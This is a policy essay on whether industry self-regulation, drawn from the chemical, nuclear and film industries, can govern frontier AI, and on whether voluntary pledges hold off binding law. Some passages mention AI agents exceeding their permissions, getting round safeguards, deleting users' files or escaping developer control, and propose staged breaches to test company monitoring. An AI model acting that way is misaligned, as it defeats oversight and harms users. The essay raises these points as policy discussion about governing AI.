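King and Lenox followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Between 130 and 160 of the companies were members, and these owned about a third of the plants. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by danger, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then compared each plant's emissions with the amount expected from a plant of the same size in the same branch of the industry.

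Companies with high emissions for their branch of the industry were more likely to be members of Responsible Care, and members improved more slowly than non-members. The gap was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, but that test was weak because few companies joined or left after 1990. The study therefore gives good reason to doubt that Responsible Care sped up its members' improvement, but only weak evidence that it slowed them down.

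Emissions from the industry as a whole fell by nearly half over the period, but only non-members improved faster after 1990 than before. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have turned public attention towards the companies outside it, in which case comparing the two groups would understate the benefit to the public. Lenox gave most of the credit for the industry's progress to public pressure and more efficient production, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

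As with the FMF, members may have differed from other companies from the start. Perhaps those that joined found pollution hardest to cut. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to get round this by looking at conditions at a company's other plants. For example, local pressure on a Dow Chemical plant in New Jersey might make membership more attractive to Dow. Joining would bring all of Dow's plants into the programme, including one in Louisiana that faced no such pressure. If pollution from the Louisiana plant then differs from that of similar plants owned by non-members, membership is a plausible cause. The method fails if Dow applies what it learns in New Jersey to the Louisiana plant.

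Using 1988–2001 data on 3,278 plants, they estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. Pollution was falling by about 4% a year across the sample, so the increase amounts to roughly four years of lost progress. The size of the estimate depends heavily on the method. In an earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, they found no average effect on pollution per employee in most of their calculations and an increase of 7–9% in a few. They did not find that membership reduced pollution on average in either version.

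The results for accidents were the opposite. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) covered 2,963 plants over the same years and estimated that membership prevented about three accidents per 100 plants each year, a reduction of 69%. Matching members with similar non-members gave a smaller reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. Even the smaller reduction would save $180 million a year.

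One possible explanation is that an explosion destroys the company's own property and makes the news, while routine emissions mostly harm other people. A company already wants to prevent explosions and will gladly take a competitor's advice on how.

### What outside certification added

The association later replaced its codes with a standard management system, and from 2005 it required members to get certified by an outside body. This should have dealt with the original programme's most obvious weakness.

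*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members and non-members before and after the change to third-party certification, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010, and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities. Neither result rules out a small benefit, but a large one would probably have shown up. Certification can confirm that a company has a management system without showing that it pollutes less.

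King takes a more favourable view of the reforms in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, where he writes that the industry responded constructively to his research after initial resistance. He reports that members became more likely to have environmental management systems that reduce toxic waste. He also found that the programme had raised chemical companies' share prices by easing public concern. A programme could achieve that effect by improving the industry's image alone. The two later studies are better evidence on certification because they measured emissions and accidents directly.

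### The nuclear industry's inspectors

The American nuclear industry founded a much stronger body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), in December 1979, after a reactor core partly melted at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, earlier that year. The chief executive of Detroit Edison told his counterparts that each of them was "a hostage of every other licensee", because one more accident could put them all out of business. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the first in-depth history of the industry's response, Rees describes INPO as a surprising success for self-regulation.

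The commission that investigated the Deepwater Horizon oil spill later studied INPO as a possible model for offshore drilling. According to the commission's account in *Changing Business as Usual*, INPO had about 400 staff and a budget of $99 million in 2010. That budget was about 33 times the FMF's revenue in fiscal 2025. INPO matched industry salaries so that its inspectors would know as much as the people they inspected.

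INPO sent a team of about 20 to each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years. Roughly a third were permanent inspectors and a third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months. The rest joined for a single inspection and could not come from the company under review. The team spent two weeks studying the plant's data and two weeks on site, where they watched staff at work and in simulator exercises. INPO then graded the plant from 1 (the best) to 5 (problems serious enough to shut it down).

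Once a year, INPO's president gathered the chief executives of all 26 utilities in private and showed them every plant's grade. An executive whose plant had received a 4 had to explain the grade immediately. One participant called this "management by embarrassment". The other executives had good reason to help, and sometimes lent a struggling plant their own experts.

INPO kept its detailed reports more private than its grades. At first it circulated them throughout the industry, but Rees noticed that inspectors wrote very tactfully because chief executives feared what a blunt report could do to them. According to *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk* (Taylor and Wolak, 2012), INPO then began sending each report only to the plant's owner, and its chief executive said this led to franker discussions. The disadvantage is that people living near a badly run plant never learn its grade.

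Weaker grades cost utilities money as well as embarrassing them, because their mutual insurer charged lower premiums for plants with top grades. The insurer also required its customers to belong to INPO or prove that they had equivalent oversight. No utility ever left INPO, and one that did would probably have had to justify keeping its insurance. Utilities also answered to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that can close a plant. INPO met with the NRC four times a year and notified it of serious problems at particular plants.

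The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how these pressures worked together. From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported pervasive safety problems at the plant, including employees asleep on the job. Its owner, Philadelphia Electric, failed to fix them despite further inspections and a stern letter from INPO's president. The NRC then ordered the plant to shut down. An industry panel convened by INPO condemned the company's plan for reopening, and in 1988 several top executives lost their jobs. Peer pressure had failed for years before the public regulator acted, although people in the industry cite the case as proof of INPO's power.

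### How much safer nuclear plants became

The performance of American reactors improved. They produced less than half of their potential output in the early 1970s and about 91% in 2010. Taylor and Wolak also cite research showing that the risk of an unplanned outage fell after Three Mile Island, most at the plants where it had been highest. INPO's own index of plant performance nearly doubled between 1995 and 2004.

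Output measures reliability more than safety, although a plant that keeps breaking down is probably not safe. The most important result, the absence of another major accident, is also hard to interpret. About 100 reactors running for 30 years add up to 3,000 reactor-years. If the true risk were one major accident in every 3,000 reactor-years, there would still be a 37% chance of having none in that time.

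INPO's effect is also hard to separate from other changes. Taylor and Wolak give it much of the credit, but they also mention several other causes. The NRC changed its oversight after the accident. Regulators and electricity markets began to reward plants for running more of the time. The number of companies operating reactors fell from 45 in 1995 to about 25, so experienced companies ran more of the plants. Every utility belonged to INPO, so members could not be compared with non-members, as they could in the chemical industry. The case for INPO therefore rests mostly on the history of how it worked, which is persuasive but cannot show how many accidents it prevented.

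The Union of Concerned Scientists has said that some of INPO's inspections lacked rigour and asked whether industry funding compromises INPO's judgement. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), by the government watchdog group POGO, quotes an NRC official who complained in 1987 that the agency had "essentially left it to the nuclear industry to regulate itself". A strong industry body can thus make a regulator complacent, even though the body depends on the regulator for much of its authority.

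### Film ratings

Hollywood's rating system has an easier job because a studio can hardly hide violence from raters who watch the whole film, and any parent who sees it can judge whether the rating was fair. The film industry's trade association uses a ratings board that King and Lenox describe as wholly independent. Cinemas enforce the ratings by turning away unaccompanied children from restricted films. King and Lenox mention the board only as an example of outside judgement and did not measure how many children get in anyway.

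Companies that run app stores and cloud services could enforce AI testing as cinemas enforce film ratings, by refusing to carry untested models. But Google, Microsoft and Amazon own large cloud businesses, so they would be policing their own models as well as their competitors'. And unlike a film rater, who can watch the whole film, an evaluator cannot test everything a model might do.

### Who joins and who keeps their word

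Studies of several programmes or many kinds of factory help to explain why Responsible Care disappointed. Michael Lenox and Jennifer Nash compared four trade-association programmes, using a sample of more than 4,000 American companies in chemicals, textiles, and pulp and paper. The more polluting companies tended to join at least one of the programmes, and the cleaner ones tended to join another. Lenox (2003) explains in *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* that the programmes that avoided attracting polluters had a history of expelling members that broke the rules. This fits the idea that a polluter won't pay to join if it expects to be expelled. But with only four programmes, some other difference between them could explain the pattern.

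Government oversight also affects whether companies do what they promise. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Facilities that had committed to police themselves were more likely to follow through if regulators watched them and their competitors closely. They were also more likely to follow through if they had committed without an explicit threat of sanctions. Facilities with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to follow through.

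Toffel and Short studied a self-policing programme run by the Environmental Protection Agency. On average, participating facilities had fewer abnormal releases of toxic pollution, but the evidence for this came from facilities with clean records. There was none for those with worse histories, according to Government Executive's *Assessing the New Regulatory Regime* (2008). Regulators also reduced their scrutiny of participants. Less scrutiny saves inspectors' time at a well-run factory, but at a badly run one it removes the pressure that makes self-policing work.

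The finding about threats can be reconciled with the case for expulsion. Managers who volunteer for a pledge are more likely to mean it than those who sign to escape an immediate penalty, who may lose interest once the danger has passed. But even volunteers behave better when someone is watching, and Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation cannot replace ordinary enforcement.

### Whether frontier AI meets the same conditions

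The cases suggest that five conditions help self-regulation work. The nuclear industry met all five, and frontier AI partly meets some of them.

| Condition | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO around 2010 | Frontier AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few companies | Up to 160 members and more than 1,300 companies outside | 26 utilities, all taking part | Six FMF members, with several rivals outside |
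| A shared fate | A shared reputation | One accident could close every plant | A partly shared reputation |
| Conduct that others can observe | Public data on emissions | Regular inspections of fixed sites | No settled measures of safety |
| Power to expel | On paper, never used | Leaving put insurance at risk | No published procedure |
| A regulator in reserve | Enforced pollution law, but not the codes | Could close a plant | Strong powers in the EU, weaker ones in US states |

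Frontier AI has few enough leading companies for their chief executives to meet in one room, but it is difficult to get all of them to take part. A utility needed a government licence to run a reactor, so the nuclear industry knew exactly who its members should be. A new AI developer can reach the frontier without anyone's permission, and xAI and the leading Chinese developers are not members of the Frontier Model Forum (FMF).

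AI developers also depend less on one another's safety than nuclear operators do. Taylor and Wolak point out that a country can generate electricity in other ways, so it can abandon nuclear power after an accident, as several European countries decided to do after the Fukushima disaster. Governments treat finance as essential, so banks have less reason to worry about one another's risks. AI may be closer to finance. Businesses already depend on it, and governments that see it as a contest with China would be reluctant to shut down the whole industry because of one company's accident.

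Nuclear utilities also had little to gain by taking risks, since regulators traditionally set their prices. Taylor and Wolak worry that open electricity markets have changed this. A nuclear plant costs about $15 per megawatt-hour to run, but in the summer of 2011 the price of electricity in Texas reached $3,000. At that price, a 1,000-megawatt plant would give up almost $3 million for every hour it closed for a safety check. AI developers have a similar incentive not to delay a launch, and no regulator limits what they can earn by releasing first.

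Expulsion from the FMF would have little force at present, since a developer doesn't need membership to sell its models. Insurers could change that by charging more to developers with poor ratings or refusing to cover those that avoided inspection, but they would first need ratings that predicted losses.

Of the conditions for effective self-regulation, a public regulator is the one governments can most easily supply. The EU has gone further towards this than the American states. The oil spill commission gives two examples of public authorities relying too heavily on voluntary schemes. In 2004 the SEC let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme, which its chairman called "fundamentally flawed" when he ended it four years later. American electricity companies managed their coal ash under a voluntary plan after political opposition blocked regulation, and in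 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of the ash.

AI differs most clearly from nuclear power in what inspectors would examine. Reactors stay in one place, use a small number of known designs and run for decades, so an inspection every two years makes sense. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in the summer of 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra in November. On INPO's timetable, several generations of models could be released and replaced between inspections.

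Borrowing inspectors from competitors would also be awkward. The oil spill commission heard that drilling companies might resist a body like INPO because inspectors would see proprietary technology. An Anthropic engineer who spent two weeks inside OpenAI would learn much that had nothing to do with safety, and the visit could raise antitrust questions. Permanent staff bound by strict confidentiality rules would be safer, but companies would lose some of the learning that INPO's exchanges made possible.

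Even with full access, AI inspectors would lack agreed measures of safe performance. A chemical plant's emissions can be measured in pounds and a reactor's unexpected shutdowns can be counted, but experts can still dispute how much danger a model's score on the Virology Capabilities Test indicates. King and Lenox warned that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries, and they could draw on data from a law that made companies report the same chemicals every year.

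The nearest AI equivalent to an unplanned reactor shutdown might be an agent exceeding its permissions or getting round a safeguard. An industry body could define such events and count them at every member company. But the count would depend on how hard each company looked, so a developer that monitored its agents closely could appear more dangerous than one that barely checked. King and Lenox had the same worry about chemical companies that measured their emissions carefully. Inspectors would have to test the monitoring, for example by staging a harmless breach and seeing whether the company noticed.

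## Whether voluntary bodies hold off binding law

A voluntary programme can help an industry politically even if it does little for safety. The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, for example, eased public concern about chemical companies, although researchers found no sign that it reduced pollution. Critics suspect that AI developers want a similar benefit from their pledges and joint bodies.

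Companies forestall a law when they act voluntarily so that lawmakers pass a weaker binding rule or none at all. Economists often call this "preemption", but it is different from federal pre-emption, in which a US federal law overrides state law. Forestalling has happened only if companies offered something voluntary and lawmakers did less because of it, so evidence that companies dislike regulation is not enough to show it.

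### How companies can make a law not worth fighting for

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) gives the standard economic account. In its model, people who want a law have to organise and campaign for it, which takes time and money. Companies act first, and if they do enough voluntarily, the extra protection from a law is no longer worth the time and money, so people don't campaign.

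Suppose, using invented figures, that full protection from some danger is worth 100 to the public. A law would deliver 80, because no law works perfectly, and campaigning for it would cost 30, leaving the public with 50. If companies voluntarily deliver 50, the public does just as well without the campaign. If the campaign would cost 60, companies need to deliver only 20.

| | Campaign costs 30 | Campaign costs 60 |
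|---|---|---|
| Protection under the law | 80 | 80 |
| What the public has left after paying for the campaign | 50 | 20 |
| Least that companies must deliver to forestall the law | 50 | 20 |
| Protection lost compared with the law | 30 | 60 |

The public can still gain from this. If companies cautiously deliver 55, people get less protection than the 80 the law would have given them, but they are 5 better off overall because they avoid the campaign's cost of 30. The companies also gain, since providing 55 costs them less than providing 80.

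That conclusion depends on treating the public as a single group that pays for its own campaigns. In practice, a few charities and volunteers might pay the full 30, and everyone else would get the law's benefit of 80 for free. When companies forestall the law with voluntary measures worth 55, the campaigners save their money but the rest of the public loses 25.

Maxwell and colleagues also looked for the effect in data on toxic chemicals. They used membership of conservation groups to measure the threat of regulation, and found that companies cut their toxic releases when the threat grew. This is good evidence that political pressure prompts voluntary action, but weaker evidence that the action then stopped any law. People who join conservation groups may also pressure companies as customers or neighbours.

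Companies have other reasons to volunteer. In *Green Firms Bearing Gifts*, Lyon mentions that pollution may be a symptom of inefficient production, so that cutting it also cuts costs. An AI developer might likewise test its agents carefully, even without the threat of a law, because customers don't want an agent that deletes their files.

The threat of regulation matters more in a later model by Egorov and Harstad, in *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, which adds activists who can boycott a company. If there is no public regulator, activists boycott to make the company regulate itself. If there is one, the company regulates itself to keep the regulator away, and activists boycott to bring the regulator in. A voluntary promise may therefore depend on a legislature that could act, and companies may lose interest in the promise once the legislature becomes less likely to do so.

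The first model implies the same. Public alarm after an accident lowers the cost of campaigning, because people already care and legislators already want to meet campaigners, so companies have to offer more. If the cost rises from 30 to 60 when attention moves on, companies can cut what they deliver from 50 to 20 without prompting a new campaign. A statute would still require 80 until lawmakers changed it.

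### Promises that nobody can check

So far we have assumed that the public knows exactly what companies deliver. Suppose instead that companies promise 50, the public believes them, and they deliver 10. People who would have had 50 after a campaign now have 10, so believing the promise leaves them 40 worse off.

Public suspicion makes it harder for honest companies to hold off a law with voluntary promises. If people think there is an even chance that a promise of 50 is worth only 10, they value it at 30 and campaign for the law. An honest company would have to promise 90 to raise that average to 50. Since 90 is more than the law would demand, the company would do better to accept the law or pay for a check that proves it is delivering 50.

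AI companies are in roughly this position, since outsiders can rarely tell how well a developer follows its own safety framework. Independent audits would therefore help an honest developer politically as well as improve safety, which gives companies one reason to accept them.

*Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* cites earlier work on both sides of this question. Self-regulation can benefit society by saving some of the costs of making rules, but the benefit may be smaller than under public regulation and depends on companies making a genuine effort. *Greenwashing and public demand for government regulation* explains how an industry can still benefit from shallow measures. If all its companies adopt the same ones, none loses ground to a competitor and all gain some protection from political pressure, but they risk a public backlash if someone exposes how little they are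 doing.

### Experiments with voters, activists and officials

The model assumes that people weigh costs against benefits. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, tested how real people respond to companies' voluntary environmental programmes. They presented such programmes to voters, activists and government officials, who press for environmental rules or make them, and measured the effect on how much they wanted government regulation. The Audubon Society, a bird conservation group, helped the researchers reach the activists.

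Relatively modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek much stricter regulation. This worked even on activists and officials, who might be expected to recognise a weak offer more easily than the average voter. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry took part.

These were answers in a survey about the environment, and an official who tells a researcher that a law seems less urgent may still vote for it. Unlike American voters in the autumn of 2026, the participants had also not been following months of news about accidents. But the experiments show that forestalling could work without any lobbying, just because people hear that the industry is dealing with the problem.

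The finding about full participation applies to AI, since a legislator can easily object that xAI and Mistral are outside the FMF. The White House pact of September 2026 brought in xAI but not Mistral. A body that covered every frontier developer would be the most useful for safety and also the most persuasive argument against a law.

### What AI companies have asked lawmakers for

The AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* says that in 2023 companies insisted they were very concerned about safety and firmly "pro-regulation". The institute, which is critical of the industry, calls these promises fickle. Companies' positions on actual bills give that judgement some support, but they differ from company to company.

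California's SB 1047 was an early test. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety protocols, hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it in 2024, and OpenAI argued that rules on the risks of these models should come from the federal government. Anthropic first asked for changes and, after legislators made many of them, told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk of xAI supported the bill.

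California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that it singled out models by their size and cost, whether or not people used them for anything risky. Members of the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) opposed the binding law, but Newsom did not base the veto on the companies' pledges, so it does not show that their voluntary work defeated the bill.

In August 2025, while California was debating SB 53, OpenAI asked Governor Newsom to treat developers as complying with state rules if they had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. Under that proposal, a company could have satisfied the state rules by signing a voluntary agreement. California enacted SB 53 the following month.

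Companies have also spent more on lobbying. *The AI midterms have already begun*, from the AI policy publication Transformer, reports that in one quarter of 2025 Meta spent $5.8 million, Nvidia $1.9 million, Anthropic $1.01 million and OpenAI $920,000. The Anthropic and OpenAI figures were records for those companies. Meta's spending that quarter was nearly twice the FMF's revenue for all of fiscal 2025.

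Those totals don't show what the companies wanted. Meta lobbies on many subjects besides frontier AI, and Anthropic had just endorsed SB 53. Money for election campaigns is easier to interpret because the groups that receive it state their positions.

*The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) describes the backers of two networks of super PACs that competed in 2026. Super PACs can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't give the money to candidates. Leading the Future wanted one federal law to override the states' laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave another $25 million. Public First wanted binding rules for frontier developers. Anthropic gave $40 million to the non-profit behind it, including $20 million that Transformer reported early in the year in *Alex Bores wants to fix Dems’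 AI problem*.

By 6 November, groups on Leading the Future's side had spent $27.9 million on the elections, while groups that favoured stricter rules had spent $44.4 million. Some of the groups favouring stricter rules get money from teachers' unions and Democratic donors. The industry therefore did not spend as one bloc against regulation, and two founders of the FMF had close links to opposite sides.

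### Why overriding the states matters

Federal pre-emption is different from forestalling, but it can make forestalling easier. Campaigners can now choose whichever legislature is most receptive. In the earlier example, winning a law might cost them 30 in California and 60 in Congress. If Congress barred states from regulating frontier AI, campaigners would have only the 60 option, and companies could forestall a law by delivering 20 instead of 50.

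Some in the industry responded to state laws by asking for a federal one. After California passed SB 53, the Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group, said that Congress should now "advance a unified, national framework", according to Transformer. Companies have a fair argument, since 50 different sets of rules would be expensive to follow and might not make anyone safer. But removing the state rules before Congress has agreed on a replacement would be dangerous.

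Republicans in Congress tried to do roughly that in 2025 with a moratorium on state AI laws. It failed in the summer when Senator Marsha Blackburn abandoned her deal with Senator Ted Cruz, as Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* recounts. The Senate then voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from a budget bill. In December President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

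That same month New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, changed the RAISE Act to make it more like SB 53. A headline in Transformer said she "guts" it. The legislature had passed maximum penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, ten times the figures in the final law. This fits the weaker form of forestalling, in which a law passes but requires less. But the governor was under pressure from lobbyists and from a president hostile to state laws, and either could explain the change even if voluntary pledges had no effect.

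### The FMF and the companies behind it

The FMF has a policy against lobbying, so it should not be blamed for everything its members do. Members can disagree about a bill, as they did over SB 1047, while their specialists continue to meet in its working groups.

The FMF still communicates with lawmakers and officials through testimony and written comments. American disclosure rules generally don't count either as lobbying, but both can influence policy. Members' own lobbyists can also tell lawmakers about their company's work with the FMF.

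No legislator, official or member company seems to have publicly cited the FMF's existence as a reason not to legislate. Opponents of AI bills have mostly used other arguments, such as competition with China, the burden on small companies and the confusion of having many state laws. People may have made the FMF argument privately, but if it had persuaded many legislators, it would probably have come up in a speech, a hearing or a veto message by now.

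Some public references, however, suggest that voluntary bodies do not hold off binding law. The sponsors of the Schiff–Banks antitrust bill treated the FMF as something a law could build on. The 2023 White House commitments, which called for such a forum, were a stopgap until regulation arrived.

### Anthropic's draft bill

A company that wants to limit regulation can also help write it. On 16 October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to a few congressional offices. Safety advocates were especially angry because Anthropic had long presented itself as the developer most willing to accept strict rules.

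Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyber attack or a model escaping its developer's control, according to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026).

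*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) compares Anthropic's draft bill with the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July. Both would require outside evaluators to assess developers for catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER Act would set standards for those evaluators and license them, whereas Anthropic's draft would let them certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that self-certified evaluators would compete to sell "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". Auditors in Gujarat behaved in much the same way when factories chose and paid them.

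The procedure for stopping a model would be slow. The Commerce Department would have to make a detailed case to a federal court, separate from any evaluator's findings, and the judge would not have to defer to the department or the evaluator. The judge would also have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the campaign group Encode pointed out that the draft did not tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) opens with his reaction, "viscerally angry".

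Both bills would override the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois while leaving child safety laws alone. Anthropic's draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. It would never let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or define a safe model, so any stricter rule would need another Act of Congress. Hashim thought the bill could end up "forestalling stronger regulation in future".

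In this case a weak law, rather than a voluntary promise, would forestall a stronger law, and the same arithmetic applies. Suppose a weak federal law delivers benefits worth 55 and a strong one would deliver 80. Replacing the weak law would add only 25, so a campaign costing 30 is no longer worthwhile. Campaigners who accept a modest bill as a first step may find that nobody will fund a campaign for a stronger one.

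An Anthropic spokesperson defended the draft, saying it contained "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on" (TechSpot, *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion*, 2026). Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal affairs team, wrote that the draft translated ideas the company had advocated for months into legislative text and left out some that it would like to see in law (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, 2026).

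Cimino said Anthropic wanted any override of state laws to be "narrow, even scalpel-like", and only in return for a very strong federal standard. He promised to revise the wording so that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down a model. He also argued that some members of Congress would not vote for a bill that put no limit on regulation. He said the power to block models is large enough to need protection against abuse, but the bar for using it should not be so high that nobody ever does. The damage thresholds came from California's law.

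Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who supports stricter rules, replied that the draft was nothing like a very strong federal standard. He said a government facing a dangerous model needs to take it down first and argue in court afterwards. He accepted that officials might abuse this power, but they had already used export controls to force Anthropic's Fable 5 off the market, and he thought a formal procedure that a company could quickly challenge would be better than that.

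The thresholds are an example of a compromise that stayed in use beyond its original purpose. California uses its figures to define the risks that a developer must write about. Anthropic's draft used similar figures to decide when the government may stop a model, which is a much more demanding use. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face might never cause $1 billion in damage, but officials could still have good reason to want the model offline while they investigated.

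Hashim said the draft improved on the FRONTIER Act in some ways. It had good provisions on developers' security, and it covered models that escape containment and AI that automates AI research. A company trying only to avoid regulation would have had little reason to add those. Hashim thought Anthropic was trying to protect itself after erratic treatment by the government. That motive is more ordinary than a plan to prevent regulation, but it could lead to the same weak enforcement.

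### Laws that passed anyway

Voluntary pledges have not stopped several governments from passing binding laws. The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024, after the White House commitments and the founding of the Frontier Model Forum (FMF). California, New York and Illinois later passed their own laws. In November 2026 Australia set out a plan for six duties, which could still change before it becomes law.

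Legislators in some of these places borrowed from company frameworks, so voluntary work may have sped up legislation. Companies that already publish a framework have less reason to oppose a rule requiring one.

The borrowing may also have made the laws milder. SB 1047 would have required outside audits, but SB 53, which passed after most leading developers had published frameworks, does not require them. Legislators who saw companies already describing their safeguards might have settled for making those descriptions compulsory. The change may also reflect the advice of an expert panel that Newsom consulted after vetoing SB 1047, which recommended starting with transparency. Illinois then added audits, so the voluntary frameworks did not permanently limit what a state would require.

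Companies have also called for binding rules. Microsoft now supports compulsory government testing, and at the end of November Dario Amodei again asked Congress to regulate every frontier developer. Terry (2026) writes in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's proposals have met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic".

Such calls suggest that not all the leading developers want to avoid law, but a company risks little by calling for regulation in general terms if Congress seems unlikely to act. A company may also want a rule that it already meets and its competitors do not. Its response to a specific bill that would cost it money is a better guide to its position. Anthropic's record on specific bills is mixed. It eventually came out in favour of SB 1047 and endorsed SB 53, but then circulated a federal draft that would have overridden SB 53.

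### Intention, effect and coincidence

There is strong evidence that some companies lobbied to hold off binding law, but only weak evidence that they set up voluntary bodies for that purpose. OpenAI, Google and Meta openly opposed SB 1047, and wealthy investors financed a campaign to override state laws. Nobody has produced a memo or a witness to show that the founders created the FMF to prevent legislation. They were under political pressure at the time, and could have been trying to satisfy the government, delay a law or prepare for one.

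Evidence of an effect on lawmakers is even weaker. Congress has passed no law on frontier models, but it often fails to regulate technology for reasons unrelated to voluntary programmes. Before the FMF existed, it had already spent years debating a general privacy law without passing one. The experiments by Malhotra and colleagues make an effect plausible, and some pledges may have made some legislators less eager to legislate, but no bill is known to have failed for that reason.

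In September 2026 the White House chose a pledge over new rules, but it had in effect shelved its draft order for an AI regulator before the companies signed. So although the pledge looks like the best case of forestalling regulation, it is better explained as a result of the administration's reluctance to regulate than as its cause. Officials can now point to it, though, when asked why they have not done more.

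Coincidence is a particular problem in 2026 because the same accidents could have affected everyone at once. The Hugging Face break-in gave companies safety reasons to slow down, voters reasons to worry and legislators reasons to write bills. A company that announced new safeguards in September might have been trying to forestall a law, or it might have been frightened by what had happened.

Researchers could get better evidence by repeating the experiments with AI as the subject. They could tell half of a sample of state legislators about the September pact, tell the other half nothing, and ask both whether they support the same bill. They could then tell some of the first group that the companies choose their own auditors. If support for the bill fell after the first message and recovered after the second, the pact would be reducing support for regulation mainly among legislators who did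 not know how it worked.

### What the November midterms changed

The threat of a federal law is now much more credible. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) wrote the morning after the election that they might hold 56 seats in the Senate and as many as 261 in the House. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so with 56 seats the Democrats would need four Republican votes. Hashim expected Congress to pass a bill stronger than the FRONTIER Act in the first few months of 2027, with compulsory testing, government approval of the most powerful models and a narrower override of state laws.

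Revell (2026) notes in *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI* that President Trump can still veto an AI bill. By Hashim's early figures, Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives to override him. Hashim thought Trump might sign a bill anyway, because he hates losing and AI companies would soften their opposition. This guess is reasonable, though Hashim also calls Trump unpredictable.

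Observers disagree about how much AI affected the result. Hashim thought it had decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* credited the Democrats' success partly to growing anxiety about AI and technology. In an NBC exit poll that Gage cites, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. The question combined the two, so many of those voters may have been thinking about electricity bills rather than dangerous models.

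Campaign spending did little for the industry's opponents of regulation. Leading the Future lost all three competitive general-election races it entered. The Democrats Public First backed won while its Republicans mostly lost, which suggests that the national swing mattered more than advertising. Legislators may still conclude that they have little to fear from the industry's money if they vote for an AI bill, though Leading the Future has more than $20 million left for future races.

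In the model's terms, campaigning for a law has become easier, so companies would have to offer more to prevent one. Since the election, the signatories of the September pact have accepted dates for hiring auditors, and Anthropic has delayed its next model. Both steps could be responses to the new Congress or to the summer's accidents. The companies' behaviour after a vote should be better evidence. If a bill fails in 2027 and they then let the audits lapse, the threat of a law had probably kept the audits going.

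## When private governance can do the work of law

If the new Congress passes a law on frontier AI in 2027, it will have to decide how much of the regulatory work to leave to private bodies. Some people would leave them nearly all of it, while others think private bodies can advise or inspect but cannot replace a public authority. Most detailed proposals fall in between.

### The case for leaving it to private bodies

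A private body can change a test as soon as its members agree, while a legislature may need years. California's newest AI law gives a state agency until January 2028 just to write criteria for approving auditors, and developers will release several generations of models before then. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Regulatory gaps and democratic oversight*, informal industry rules are usually quicker to write and easier to adapt than laws. However, governments may later turn these rules into law, even though nobody represented the public when companies wrote them.

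Private bodies are fast only when their members agree. The Frontier Model Forum's members took a year to settle the terms of their information-sharing agreement. A legislature can also create a duty once and let specialists update the tests for meeting it. FINRA's minor rule changes take effect on publication, and the SEC then has 60 days to reverse them (Thomas 2026, *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*). An AI law could copy this arrangement and get most of the speed of private rulemaking without giving up supervision.

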